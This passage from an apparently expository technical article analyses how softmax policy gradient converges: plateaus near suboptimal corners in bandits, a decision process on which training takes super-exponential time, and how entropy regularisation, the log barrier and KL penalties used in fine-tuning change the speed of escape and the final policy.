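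The exact solution also explains why swapping 1% and 5% matters so much. Under the flow, an action that starts no more likely than the best action can never overtake it. The policy can therefore stall near a suboptimal corner only if that corner's action starts out more likely than the best action.

Mei and colleagues ran 20 simulations of a six-armed bandit with random rewards between 0 and 1, random initial policies and a step size of 0.4. They called an initialization good if the best arm had a probability of at least 0.99 after 30,000 iterations, and bad otherwise. Runs from bad initializations stayed near suboptimal corners, with the best arm's probability close to zero. These runs did converge when continued, as the theory requires, but took many orders of magnitude longer.

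This grouping sorts the runs by outcome, so it does not isolate the effect of the initial policy. Still, poor starting policies are a more likely cause of the slow runs than small reward gaps alone. If the two best arms start with equal probability and the other arms are ignored, reaching 0.99 takes more than 30,000 iterations only when the gap between the best two rewards is below about 0.0045. With random rewards for six arms, the gap is that small about 3% of the time.

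With five arms, the same paper plots runs that pass several suboptimal corners in turn. The error falls in steps, with a plateau at each corner. The near-corner equations predict this pattern when several successively better suboptimal actions all start out more likely than the best one. Someone who sees the reward rise sharply and then level off cannot tell from the curve whether another plateau will follow.

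Mei and Osband varied the reward gap Δ and kept the initial logits fixed at −1, 5 and 1. The rewards were 1, 1 − Δ and 0, with nine values of Δ from 0.5 down to 0.01. They integrated the flow in steps of 1 and recorded the escape time, when the best action's logit overtook that of the corner action. The escape time grew faster than 1/Δ.

The exact solution gives a wait of about 1,400 units for Δ = 0.5, 46,500 for 0.1 and 4.9 million for 0.01. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the wait about 105 times longer, close to the factor of 100 in an inverse-square law. For a fixed start, the wait grows quadratically in 1/Δ as the gap shrinks, although Mei and Osband describe their curve as consistent with exponential lower bounds from earlier work.

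Their paper also misstates the starting policy. It gives probabilities of about 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, but the stated logits, which their code uses, give the corner action a probability of 0.98. This matters for reproducing the curve, because with the printed probabilities and Δ = 0.1, the approximate formula gives an escape time of about 8,000, roughly a sixth of the true value.

### A proved lower bound

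The calculations so far concern particular bandits, and mostly the flow rather than discrete steps. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* contains a theorem for gradient ascent itself. It considers any step sizes up to 1 and states that some initial policy and some positive constant C exist for which the error stays at or above 0.9Δ until at least

t₀ = C/(Δπ₀(a*)),

where π₀(a*) is the initial probability of the best action.

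As stated, this claim is weak. It guarantees only one bad start and allows C to depend on that start, so a small enough C would make it trivial. The proof establishes much more, using a bandit in which the best arm's reward is b + Δ and every other arm's is b. It shows that the same constant, C = 2/99, works for every start that gives the best arm a probability of at most 1/11.

When all wrong arms have the same expected reward, the error is Δ(1 − π(a*)), so an error of at least 0.9Δ means that the best arm has a probability of at most 0.1. The proof first shows that the gradient's length is at most √2 Δπ(a*)(1 − π(a*)). Because expected reward has limited curvature, a step of size at most 1 then raises π(a*) by at most (9/2)Δπ(a*)². So 1/π(a*) falls by at most 4.5Δ per iteration. If Δ is 1 and 1/π(a*) starts at 1,000, it takes at least 220 iterations to fall to 10.

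The theorem's constant gives only 20 iterations for this case, because the last line of the proof trades accuracy for a simpler formula. The two-action flow takes 500 units of time, or about 500 iterations at a step size of 1, so the intermediate inequality is within a factor of about 2.3 of the true value. Mei and colleagues found the same dependence on the initial probability π₀(a*) in simulations where the wrong arms had equal rewards. On a log-log plot, the slope of the escape time against π₀(a*) approached −1 as π₀(a*) shrank.

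The theorem speaks of escaping a suboptimal corner, but its proof needs only a small π₀(a*). The policy may spread the remaining probability over many tied arms and be nowhere near deterministic. The wait is then longer, if anything. With K arms and equal probabilities on the wrong ones, the flow equation becomes

dp/dt = (K/(K − 1)) Δ p² (1 − p)².

For large K this is half the speed of the two-action case.

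The choice of rewards imposes two further limits. First, no action in the construction is worse than the tied ones, so the best arm's probability never falls and the self-trapping that produced the delay of 46,000 units does not occur. Second, the bound does not apply to every bandit. If the policy initially favours an arm far worse than the best one, the speed of escape depends on the difference in reward between those two arms, which can be much larger than Δ. The fast run of 100 iterations started at such a corner.

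The theorem does not cover larger steps. Mei and colleagues report that neither large step sizes nor normalising the gradient worked well in simple bandits, and they propose a different map from logits to probabilities, the escort transform.

### In what sense the wait is exponential

In a bandit, the escape time is roughly proportional to 1/π₀(a*) with two actions and, for a given π₀(3), to 1/π₀(a*)² deep in the three-action trap. It is therefore polynomial in the inverse probability, but the probability falls exponentially as the logit falls. Writers, including Mei and Osband, often describe these plateaus as exponentially long, which is correct for a bandit only if one measures the start by its logits.

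If the worse of two actions has a logit L higher than the better one's, the escape time is exactly (L + sinh L)/Δ, which is close to e^L/(2Δ) once L exceeds about 4. Each further unit of L then multiplies the escape time by about 2.7. With three actions, the escape time is roughly proportional to exp(θ(2) + θ(3) − 2θ(1)), so lowering the best action's logit θ(1) by one unit multiplies the escape time by about 7.4.

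Gradient ascent on a two-action bandit can't create such a lead quickly, because the logit difference grows only logarithmically with time. If training starts from even odds and the two rewards later swap, the symmetry of the equation means that returning to even odds takes exactly as long as the training before the swap. A plateau much longer than the training before it needs a lead from another source, such as a different kind of training, or a third action as in the slow run of 7,000 iterations.

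Pretraining gives a language model leads of this kind before fine-tuning begins. Suppose each prompt had its own table of logits, with one entry per response, and a single correct response had a probability of one in a million and the only nonzero reward. The flow would need between 500,000 and a million units of time to raise that probability to one half, depending on how the wrong responses share the remaining probability. Graded rewards could add a delay like the one the third action causes, for example if a common, mediocre answer earned 0.9 and common nonsense earned 0.

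Real models share parameters between responses, so these numbers are not forecasts for them. With rewards of 0 and 1, gradient flow raises the total probability P of success at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If P is small and split equally among 1,000 correct responses, they contribute about P²/1,000 to this rate, whereas a single correct response with probability P would contribute about P². A network whose shared parameters captured what the correct responses have in common could raise all their probabilities at once.

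Training on a bandit from a uniform policy never takes exponentially long, because the error bound of 5K²/t is polynomial in the number of arms, K. Training from that start can take exponential time only if the problem has more than one state.

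## A decision process on which training takes exponential time

In a problem with several states, the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. An action can therefore be the worst choice early in training and become the best once the policy has improved in other states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, used this dependence to construct a decision process on which softmax policy gradient needs an extremely large number of iterations, even from a uniform initial policy.

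### The lower bound

The theorem covers tabular softmax policies, exact gradients and any constant step size η below (1 − γ)²/5. All actions start with equal probability, and training starts in every state equally often. For every discount factor γ above 0.96 and every large enough number of states S, there is a decision process with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1 on which the method needs at least

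(c₁/η) S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

iterations before the error, averaged over all states, falls to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and "large enough" means at least c₃/(1 − γ)^6 for a third constant. The best achievable value in the main states is close to 1, so an error of 0.07 is a modest target.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter, and equals 100 for γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues call the growth super-exponential because the effective horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent. For a fixed γ, the bound is polynomial in S, but its degree grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

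The range of step sizes includes all those for which the earlier convergence theorems hold. Training on this process therefore reaches the best policy, and its error eventually falls like 1/t.

### The chain

The process is a chain of H positions, where H is proportional to the effective horizon. Most positions have a primary state and an auxiliary state, which the paper calls an adjoint state. At positions 1 and 2, a large group of identical buffer states replaces the primary state. The table gives approximate rewards for γ close to 1.

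| State and action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer state, wrong action | −1 | End |
| Buffer state, right action | 1 | End |
| Auxiliary state s, stop | 0.5 | End |
| Auxiliary state s, continue | 0 | Primary state s, or a buffer state if s is 1 or 2 |
| Primary state s, stop | 0.5 | End |
| Primary state s, continue | 0 | Auxiliary state s − 1 |
| Primary state s, gamble | Very slightly less than for stopping | Auxiliary state s − 2 with a tiny probability p, otherwise the end |

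The best policy always continues and takes the right action in the buffer states. From primary state 5, it passes through auxiliary state 4, primary state 4, auxiliary state 3, primary state 3 and auxiliary state 2 to a buffer state, where it collects almost 1. This requires seven right choices in a row, and a wrong choice on the way yields at most about 0.5.

The buffer states learn slowly because there are so many of them. Training maximises the average value over all S starting states, so each buffer state contributes only about 1/S of the objective, and learning the right action there takes on the order of S/η iterations. The primary and auxiliary states receive much larger gradients because each has its own large group of booster states, which lead straight into it and so raise the share of time the policy spends there.

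### How training suppresses the right action

With γ = 0.99, stopping at primary state 5 is worth 0.4795. Continuing is worth at most 0.4771 until the value of primary state 4 passes about 0.487, because until then auxiliary state 4 is worth no more than stopping. Under the best policy, continuing from state 5 would be worth 0.904. The gradient is computed from the current values, so the update lowers the logit of continuing, which is the right change as long as the rest of the policy stays the same.

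The gamble and stopping differ in value by only a few millionths. Stopping is slightly better until primary state 3 passes its own threshold. After that, the gamble is slightly better, because its small chance of moving to auxiliary state 3 is worth more than the fixed bonus for stopping. Continuing still has a lower value than both, and its logit is no higher than before.

Eventually the policy in state 4 improves enough to make continuing the best action in state 5 by a wide margin. By then the policy almost never continues from state 5, so the logit of continuing barely rises. Probability keeps shifting from stopping to gambling, until the logit of stopping has fallen almost as low as that of continuing. The policy in state 5 is then close to the corner where it always gambles, and moving away from that corner takes a long time, as in the bandit calculation.

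### Why the wait grows as a power

Let T be the number of iterations that state 3 needed to pass its threshold, leaving out constant factors. Li and colleagues prove that by then the logit of continuing in state 5 is at most −½ log T, where log is the natural logarithm. For T = 10^6 this is −6.9. Once the logit of stopping has fallen to about the same level, the logit of the gamble must be at least 13.8, because the three logits always sum to zero. It then exceeds the logit of continuing by at least 20.7, so the probability of continuing is at most about T^(−3/2) = 10^−9. The time to escape is inversely proportional to this probability, so state 5 needs at least about T^(3/2) = 10^9 iterations.

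The power of 1.5 requires the third action, the gamble. With only stopping and continuing, the two logits would be equal and opposite, continuing would have a probability of about 1/T, and the wait would be proportional to T, as in the earlier result for a two-action bandit whose rewards swap during training. Each position in the chain would multiply the wait by some factor. With the gamble, the convergence time at each position is at least about the 1.5th power of the convergence time two positions earlier.

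Suppose state 2 takes 10^6 iterations. Ignoring constants again, states 4, 6 and 8 then take 10^9, 10^13.5 and about 10^20. A computer running a million iterations per second would finish state 2 in one second, state 4 in 17 minutes, state 6 in one year and state 8 in more than three million years. Applying the recursion k times multiplies the exponent by 1.5^k, and k can be as large as about H/2. Since H is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), this produces the double exponential in the theorem.

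The primary and auxiliary states are such a small share of all states that, on their own, they would barely affect the average error. Li and colleagues therefore give each booster state a second action that usually ends the episode with a reward of about 0.45. The policy's value at the booster states stays below the optimum until the main states they lead to are learned. Booster states can make up just over 36% of all states, and until then at least 90% of them have an error above 0.22, which gives an average error of about 0.07.

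### Possible causes of the delay

The gradients are exact, so sampling noise does not contribute to the exponential training time. Value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of its successors, solves the same chain in only S steps (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Structure Matters*).

Training also starts from every state with equal probability, so neither of the two coverage factors in Mei and colleagues' upper bound for decision processes can exceed the number of states, S. Every other factor except the trajectory constant c is polynomial in S and the effective horizon, so c must be super-exponentially small. The construction still relies on uneven coverage in a milder sense. The booster states direct many more visits to the primary states than any single buffer state receives, so the policy in the primary states adapts to bad buffer states long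 before the buffer states improve.

A bad initial policy doesn't explain the slow training either. For a bandit with three arms and a uniform initial policy, the earlier bound of 5K²/t guarantees an error below 0.07 after about 640 iterations. That guarantee relies on fixed rewards, but in the chain the ranking of the actions changes during training, and the policy makes the optimal action very unlikely before the final ranking appears. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) says its bandit results are difficult to extend to decision processes for this reason, because the current action values may have a different order from the optimal action values even if the logits respect the optimal order.

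The underlying limitation is that a gradient measures the effect of each small change with the rest of the policy held fixed. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a policy departs from its usual action with a small probability x at each step. A gain that requires two departures is of order x², so it contributes nothing to the derivative at x = 0. The paper concerns policies that cannot represent every choice, whereas a tabular softmax policy can represent them all and gives every action a positive probability. Such gains therefore still contribute to its gradient, but the contribution may be extremely small.

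### How far the result reaches

The bound is a worst-case result about one constructed family of decision processes. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, call it unavoidable for softmax policy gradient without regularisation. They are right in that no analysis of the unmodified method can yield a polynomial guarantee for all decision processes, but the bound doesn't imply that training is slow on most of them.

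Li and colleagues leave the constants unspecified because they consider the numbers uninformative, but the proof contains enough detail to estimate them. At γ = 0.96, its conditions require more than 10^46 states. They also keep H below 0.19/(1 − γ), which allows only four positions, so the recursion has hardly begun. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows 18 positions and eight successive applications of the recursion. The exponent of S for the last position doubles with roughly every 18 steps added to the effective horizon.

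The recursion's constant factor is below 10^−16 at γ = 0.96, so the extra wait it guarantees exceeds the earlier wait only if the earlier wait was longer than about 10^32/η iterations. The sequence that starts at 10^6 therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem does not predict it for a small chain. The proof may well be loose, in which case the same growth would appear with far fewer states.

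The theorem limits the step size, but at γ = 0.96 the limit is 40 times the largest step in the earlier convergence theorems, and Li and colleagues note that previous work could guarantee steady improvement only up to this limit. Smaller steps don't help, because the lower bound on the number of iterations is inversely proportional to η, and the delay also occurs in the gradient flow. The theorem doesn't cover step sizes that adapt during training, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible remedy.

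The proof requires an enormous number of states, and language models have far more possible prefixes than that, but its other assumptions do not all hold for them. Training starts from prompts rather than random prefixes, the initial policy is a pretrained model, and different prefixes share parameters. The prefixes also form a tree, so only one path leads to each prefix, whereas several states in the chain lead to the same auxiliary state.

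A similar conflict could still arise in fine-tuning. Suppose a short answer earns partial credit, and a long derivation earns full credit only if the model gets every step right. While the model is bad at the later steps, the gradient favours the short answer. By the time those steps improve, the model may rarely begin the derivation. The theorem shows how severe this effect can be, but does not estimate its size in a language model.

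### Training the last decision first

If the trouble comes from learning early decisions while later ones are still bad, one remedy is to learn the later ones first. Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023) analyse this idea in *Beyond Stationarity* for problems with a fixed number of decisions, H, and no discounting. The policy has a separate table of logits for each time step. Their method, dynamic policy gradient, trains the table for the last step until it is nearly optimal, freezes it, then trains the table for the step before, and so on back to the first step.

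Freezing the later steps fixes the value of every action at the current step, so the current step becomes a set of ordinary bandits, one per state. From a uniform start, the trajectory constant c is then 1/K, as in a single bandit with K actions. When all steps train together, c is positive but unknown, and Klein and colleagues cannot rule out that it shrinks as the number of steps grows.

With exact gradients, the upper bound on the total number of iterations grows like H³ for backward training and H⁵ for simultaneous training. For a problem with ten steps, ten states per step, three actions, rewards between 0 and 1, uniform starting states and a target error of 0.1, the bound is about two million iterations for backward training and at least 900 million for simultaneous training. The 900 million figure assumes that c stays at its largest possible value of 1/3 and that the coverage is ideal.

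These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that simultaneous training is slower. Backward training also does better on a five-step toy example in the same paper. The chain of Li and colleagues gives a stronger reason to expect an advantage on hard problems, because simultaneous training provably fails to finish on it in reasonable time.

*Structure Matters* extends the method to discounted problems without a fixed end. The method first trains a policy for a single decision, freezes it, and then repeatedly adds a new decision in front of those already trained. With exact gradients, the number of iterations it needs grows roughly as the fourth power of the effective horizon and, if the starting states are uniformly distributed, linearly with the number of states. The guarantee covers every finite decision process, including the chain. The authors expect ordinary policy gradient to do just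 as well in easier environments.

Unlike simultaneous training, backward training requires that episodes can start, at each step, from every state that can occur at that point. For a language model, this would mean starting from partial responses of every length. Saved responses could supply some useful prefixes, but no dataset could cover them all.

Coordinating updates can also help in policy iteration, a different algorithm that requires a complete model of the process. Policy iteration computes the value of every action under the current policy and then switches every state to its best action at once. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct processes with at most two actions per state on which this takes exponentially many iterations. Switching only the state with the largest improvement, and recomputing the values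 each time, takes a polynomial number. The parallel with the softmax chain is only partial, because policy iteration is fast for any fixed discount factor and their construction therefore needs one exponentially close to 1.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Some algorithms with very slow worst cases are fast in practice because a small random change to a hard problem makes it easy. But according to *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), several common variants of policy iteration still need subexponential or exponential time after random perturbations of the problem.

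There seems to be no comparable analysis of softmax policy gradient. The closest evidence is for projected policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient* (2024) derives bounds that depend on a measure of a problem's complexity. In simulations of 20,000 iterations, less complex problems tended to converge faster. Projected policy gradient has no factor π(a|s) in its gradient, so these results don't indicate how often a softmax policy would get stuck.

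An informal argument suggests that the super-exponential growth in the chain needs finely tuned rewards. In the example with γ = 0.99, stopping and gambling differ by a few millionths, and the power of 1.5 depends on a switch in which of them is better partway through training. If random changes of 0.001 to the rewards made one of them permanently better, that switch would not occur, and the wait in state 5 would be roughly proportional to the time before it. Continuing would still lose probability while the later decisions were bad, because stopping beats it by 0.0024, so the suppression of actions whose benefit comes only later does not seem to need such tuning.

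## Entropy regularisation: what it speeds up and what it does not

Softmax policy gradient is slow near deterministic policies. Entropy regularisation is meant to counter this by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective, and Mei and colleagues proved that it makes convergence linear when gradients are exact. However, the guaranteed rate can still be extremely slow, the bonus changes which policy is best, and a policy that starts near a bad deterministic one still takes a long time to move away from it.

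### The regularised objective

The entropy of a policy is −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K arms are equally likely. Entropy regularisation maximises

r̄ − τ Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The gradient keeps its old form, but r(a) − τ log π(a) replaces the reward r(a). Rare arms therefore look better than they are. At τ = 0.1, an arm with probability 0.001 counts as if its reward were 0.69 higher.

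The gradient is zero only when r(a) − τ log π(a) is the same for every arm, so the optimum is π = softmax(r/τ). This policy gives every arm a positive probability, so the logits converge to finite values.

Entropy regularisation biases the optimal policy towards randomness. Since the entropy of a policy over K actions lies between 0 and log K, the regularised optimum loses at most τ log K in expected reward. Cen and Chi give the corresponding bound for decision processes with K actions per state, τ log K/(1 − γ).

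### Why convergence becomes linear

For bandits, the proof by Mei and colleagues measures how far each logit is from its target. Let ζ(a) = τθ(a) − r(a), shifted so that the entries add up to zero. At the optimum, every entry is zero. A gradient step of size η replaces ζ(a) by

ζ(a) − τη π(a) (ζ(a) − ζ̄),

where ζ̄ is the average of ζ under the policy. Each entry moves towards this average at a speed proportional to the arm's probability, so the rarest arm can hold up the rest. If τη is at most 1, the length of the vector ζ shrinks in each step by at least the factor

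1 − τη × (smallest action probability).

Because this length never grows, every logit stays within a fixed distance of its target, and the smallest action probability stays above some positive constant m. The regularised error, meaning the best value of the new objective minus its current value, is at most the squared length of ζ divided by 2τ. After t steps it is therefore at most a constant times

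exp(−2τηm(t − 1)).

The constant m replaces the trajectory constant c from the unregularised case, but it depends on the probabilities of all the arms, whereas c depends only on that of the best arm. Adding a useless arm that the policy almost never picks can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful. The paper gives an explicit value for m, which is about 10^−35 for three arms, equal initial logits and τ = 0.1.

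Mei and colleagues also prove linear convergence for decision processes, provided every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. With entropy, their lower bound on the length of the gradient is proportional to the square root of the error rather than the error itself, so each step removes a fixed share of the error. That share depends on the square of the smallest probability the policy gives any action in any state.

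### A faster rate towards a different policy

The bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 shows the conflict between bias and speed. The table's fourth column applies the contraction factor at a step size of 0.4 and sets m to the smallest probability at the optimum, which is far more optimistic than the paper's explicit value.

| Temperature | Optimal probabilities | Reward lost | Iterations per tenfold cut in error (guarantee) | The same for arms 1 and 2 alone |
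|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00009 | 0.027 | 320,000 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 0.88, 0.12, 1.3 × 10^−8 | 0.012 | 4 × 10^9 | 270 |
| 0.02 | 0.993, 0.007, 3 × 10^−20 | 0.0007 | 5 × 10^21 | 11,000 |

At τ = 0.02 the bias is negligible, but the theorem guarantees almost no progress. The largest step size it allows, 1/τ, would make the guaranteed rate 125 times faster at this temperature, which is still too slow to be useful.

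These figures describe the bound, not the speed one would observe. The error falls quickly in the last column, which leaves out arm 3 and linearises the update around the optimum. The logit of arm 3 does settle about as slowly as the bound allows, but by then the policy picks arm 3 so rarely that the logit's exact value hardly affects the reward. Before that, the probability of arm 3 falls roughly like 1/t, as it would without regularisation.

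Mei and colleagues compare their linear rate with their lower bound of order 1/t for the unregularised method, and conclude that entropy helps optimisation even when gradients are exact. But the two rates measure distances to different policies. With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, let p be the probability of the better one and z its logit minus the other's. The regularised flow is

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)(Δ − τz),

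and setting τ to zero gives the unregularised flow. Once the better action is ahead, z is positive and the bracket is smaller than Δ. From even odds, the regularised flow therefore takes longer to reach any given expected reward, whatever the temperature. It converges linearly because it approaches a policy at finite logits, and not because it collects reward any sooner.

### Leaving a plateau

On a plateau, the better action is less likely, so z is negative and the bracket exceeds Δ. If Δ = τ = 0.1 and the better action starts with probability 0.001, the logit difference is −6.9 and the bracket is 0.79 instead of 0.1, which makes the initial push about 8 times larger. The push is still multiplied by p, the factor that causes the plateau. The time until the two actions are equally likely falls from about 5,060 units of flow time to 770.

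The push grows only in proportion to the logit deficit, but the wait grows exponentially with it. The gain also depends on the ratio of τ to Δ. If Δ were 1 and τ still 0.1, the push would grow by a factor of only 1.7.

The log barrier, a bonus that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, does remove the factor p. It adds ω times the average of log π(a) over all actions. This contributes ω(1/K − π(a)) to the gradient for action a, which stays close to ω/K however rare the action becomes. The next table compares the two bonuses for two actions with Δ = 0.1 and both τ and ω set to 0.1. These settings give similar biases, because the better action ends with a probability of 0.73 under entropy and 0.71 under the log barrier.

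| Initial probability of the better action | Time to even odds, no bonus | Entropy | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 540 | 130 | 52 |
| 0.001 | 5,060 | 770 | 75 |
| 0.000001 | 5,000,000 | 364,000 | 144 |

With the log barrier, the wait grows only linearly with the logit deficit. Cen and Chi report that, for decision processes, the barrier gives a polynomial bound on the number of iterations without any trajectory constant, but the bound grows like 1/ε² for a target error of ε. They add that practitioners use the barrier less than entropy. Labbi and colleagues describe the barrier as unstable in practice and point out that its guarantee does not cover the final policy of a run.

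Entropy helps more with the three-action trap, in which a bad third action makes the best one lose probability. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and initial logits of −1, 5 and 1, the wait was about 46,500 units. At τ = 0.1, the bonus raises the best action's effective reward lead over the corner action from 0.1 to 0.7. The delay from the third action is inversely proportional to the square of this lead, and integrating the near-corner equations with the bonus gives a total wait of roughly 800 units. At τ = 0.01, the effective lead is initially 0.16 and the wait still exceeds 10,000 units.

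### Staying away from corners

Regularisation is more effective if it acts before the policy becomes nearly deterministic. Suppose training starts from even odds between two actions with Δ = 0.1, runs for 5,000 units, and then the rewards swap. Without regularisation, the policy needs another 5,000 units to return to even odds. With τ = 0.1 from the start, the logit difference can never exceed Δ/τ = 1, so the less likely action keeps a probability of at least 0.27 and the policy returns to even odds in at most 15 units.

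The same protection should matter in the chain of Li and colleagues, where softmax policy gradient makes the right action extremely unlikely while later decisions are still bad. In the example with γ = 0.99, during that phase, continuing was worth 0.0024 less than stopping. A temperature of 0.01 would keep the odds of continuing against stopping near e^−0.24, or 0.79. But with three actions, the bound on the bias at this temperature is 1.1, more than the best achievable value in the main states. Guaranteeing a bias below 0.05 requires a temperature under 0.0005, which lowers the odds to about 0.005.

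That is still far better than the one in a billion in the unregularised example. The calculation is only a rough guide, because entropy bonuses in later states also change the action values. According to Labbi and colleagues, no one has yet proved a polynomial guarantee for softmax with entropy regularisation, and the lower bound of Li and colleagues covers only the unregularised method. It therefore seems to be an open question whether entropy regularisation removes the exponential worst case for plain gradient ascent.

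### Getting rid of the bias

A fixed temperature leaves a bias that does not shrink during training, so the temperature has to fall at some point. Mei and colleagues analyse two ways of lowering it in bandits.

Two-stage training runs the regularised update first and then switches the entropy bonus off. At any temperature τ, softmax(r/τ) gives higher probability to arms with higher reward. If the regularised stage gets close enough to this policy, the best arm is the most likely one when the plain updates begin, and its probability never falls during them. The error after t₂ plain steps is then at most 5K²/t₂, the same guarantee as for a uniform start.

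The regularised stage takes on the order of e^(1/τ) iterations, or 22,000 at τ = 0.1 before constant factors, so a high temperature is preferable. But the initial policy still matters at a high temperature. With two actions, Δ = 0.1 and an initial probability of one in a million for the better action, the flow at τ = 1 needs about 39,000 units of time to make the actions equally likely. Raising the temperature further gains little, because the theorem limits the step size to 1/τ.

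With exact gradients, setting all logits to zero would give the same guarantee. Mei and colleagues argue that a uniform start is not enough when gradients are noisy, but leave that case to later work. Either option would erase what a language model learned in pretraining about which responses are plausible. A regularised stage run to convergence would do so because the regularised optimum depends only on the rewards and the temperature.

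The alternative is to lower the temperature gradually, as τ = αΔ/log t for some constant α. The update also multiplies all logits by the ratio of the old temperature to the new one, which keeps them in step with their moving target. The bias then falls like K/t^(1/α), which beats 1/t when α is below 1. The theorem adds a second term to this, proportional to

log t / exp(sum of the smallest action probabilities so far).

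This term goes to zero only if the sum in the exponent grows without limit. But if the error fell like a power of t faster than 1/t, the smallest probabilities would fall at least as fast and their sum would stay finite. The bound therefore cannot establish the faster rates that make the method attractive. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the faster rate holds in some cases, and their simulations are consistent with this.

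Both schemes require knowing the reward gap Δ, one to time the switch and the other to set the schedule. Mei and colleagues suggest ending the regularised stage when the policy stops changing, but the policy also barely changes on a plateau.

*Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient* (Aghaei, 2025) reduces the bias from entropy regularisation by halving the temperature τ in stages. Each stage runs until the remaining optimisation error is about as large as the bias at that temperature. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε^p, where p describes how quickly the optimisation problem gets harder as τ falls. In the best case, p = 1, this rate only matches that of the unregularised method.

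This result assumes that the squared length of the gradient, divided by the regularised error, is always at least a constant times τ^p. Aghaei supports this assumption with experiments but does not prove it. With two actions, the ratio near the regularised optimum is 4τq(1 − q), where q is the better action's probability. At low temperatures this is about 4τ exp(−Δ/τ), which falls faster than any power of τ as τ shrinks. The assumption can therefore hold only if every stage ends well before the policy gets that close to that optimum, which the halving schedule may ensure.

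The experiments used ten-armed bandits, with 50 random reward vectors at each of three levels of difficulty, and a bad start that gave the worst arm a logit of 12 and the others zero. With a fixed temperature of 0.1, the policy left the initial flat region quickly but never became optimal. With the halving method, it left quickly and reached the optimum. This method beat the unregularised one from the bad start, but the two performed similarly from a uniform start. The halving method does rely on some prior knowledge, because Aghaei tuned two of its constants on separate bandits. The bad start was also easy in one sense, because it made no mediocre arm more likely than the best one, so the runs did not test the three-action trap.

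### Other maps from logits to probabilities

Labbi and colleagues argue that the softmax itself causes the plateaus. They plot the entropy-regularised objective for two actions at a temperature of 1, and it still has large flat areas far from the optimum. They replace the softmax and the entropy bonus with a matched parametrisation and regulariser based on Tsallis divergences, which have a parameter α between 0 and 1. For α = 0.5, the probability of an action whose logit is lower by a large amount d shrinks like 1/d² instead of e^−d, so the objective is much less flat in those areas.

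The paper proves that policy gradient with this pair needs a number of samples polynomial in all the problem parameters, even when the error is measured without the regulariser. Its bound for softmax with entropy is exponential, but both are upper bounds, so they don't show that softmax is actually exponentially slower. The guarantee also assumes that training starts in every state with positive probability, and that a reference policy gives every action at least a fixed positive probability.

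Changing the map helps less if the policy already gives the best action little probability. In this construction, logits of zero reproduce the reference policy, so the natural reference for fine-tuning is the base model. With that choice, the initial gradient is exactly the softmax gradient, including the factor p. For two actions and α = 0.5, the unregularised flow escapes the plateau in about 1/(4Δp₀), where p₀ is the better action's initial probability. This is half the softmax time but still inversely proportional to p₀.

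Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, prove linear convergence of the regularised gradient flow for softmax policies that are not tabular. Each logit is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, so all states share the same weights. The result holds even with continuous states and actions.

In the tabular case, the proof can bound the smallest action probability separately in each state. When states share weights, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, so Chen and colleagues use a different argument. They choose features for which the regulariser becomes infinite as the weights grow. Because the objective only improves along the flow, the weights stay in a bounded region, which keeps the policy from getting arbitrarily close to a deterministic one. The resulting rate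 depends on the initial weights.

The theorem needs strong conditions. For every policy, the same features must represent the regularised action values exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. Linear decision processes satisfy this, but it will not always hold in practice. The regulariser also can't become infinite when the number of actions is finite, as it is for a language model's vocabulary, because even a deterministic policy has a finite divergence from the reference. A neural network's logits are not linear in its weights, so the result has little direct bearing on fine-tuning.

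### The penalty used in fine-tuning

A plain entropy bonus is a poor fit for language models because it favours every unlikely token, and nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose one token out of 100,000 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. At τ = 0.1, the regularised optimum gives the right token a probability of 0.18. If the actions are 10^500 complete responses, τ must be below 0.0009 before the right one gets half the probability.

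Fine-tuning therefore commonly penalises the policy for moving away from the base model. The objective is expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the base model's distribution π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions a drawn from π. If π₀ is uniform, subtracting the penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus, up to a constant.

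The penalty replaces r(a) in the gradient by r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). Training starts at the base model, where every logarithm is zero, so the penalty contributes nothing to the initial gradient. It gives no push off a plateau on which the base model already lies. With two responses, the flow is

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)(Δ − β(z − z₀)),

where z₀ is the initial logit difference. As soon as the better response gains ground, the bracket falls below Δ. For Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.001, the wait until even odds rises from 506 to about 576 units.

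The effect on the final policy is larger. At the optimum, π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β), so with the penalty, training can multiply the odds of the better response by at most e^(Δ/β). If that response starts at probability 0.001 and Δ = 1, its final probability is 0.96 for β = 0.1 but only 0.13 for β = 0.2. It can overtake the other response only if β is smaller than Δ divided by the initial logit deficit. This threshold is 0.145 here, and 0.072 if the better response starts at one in a million.

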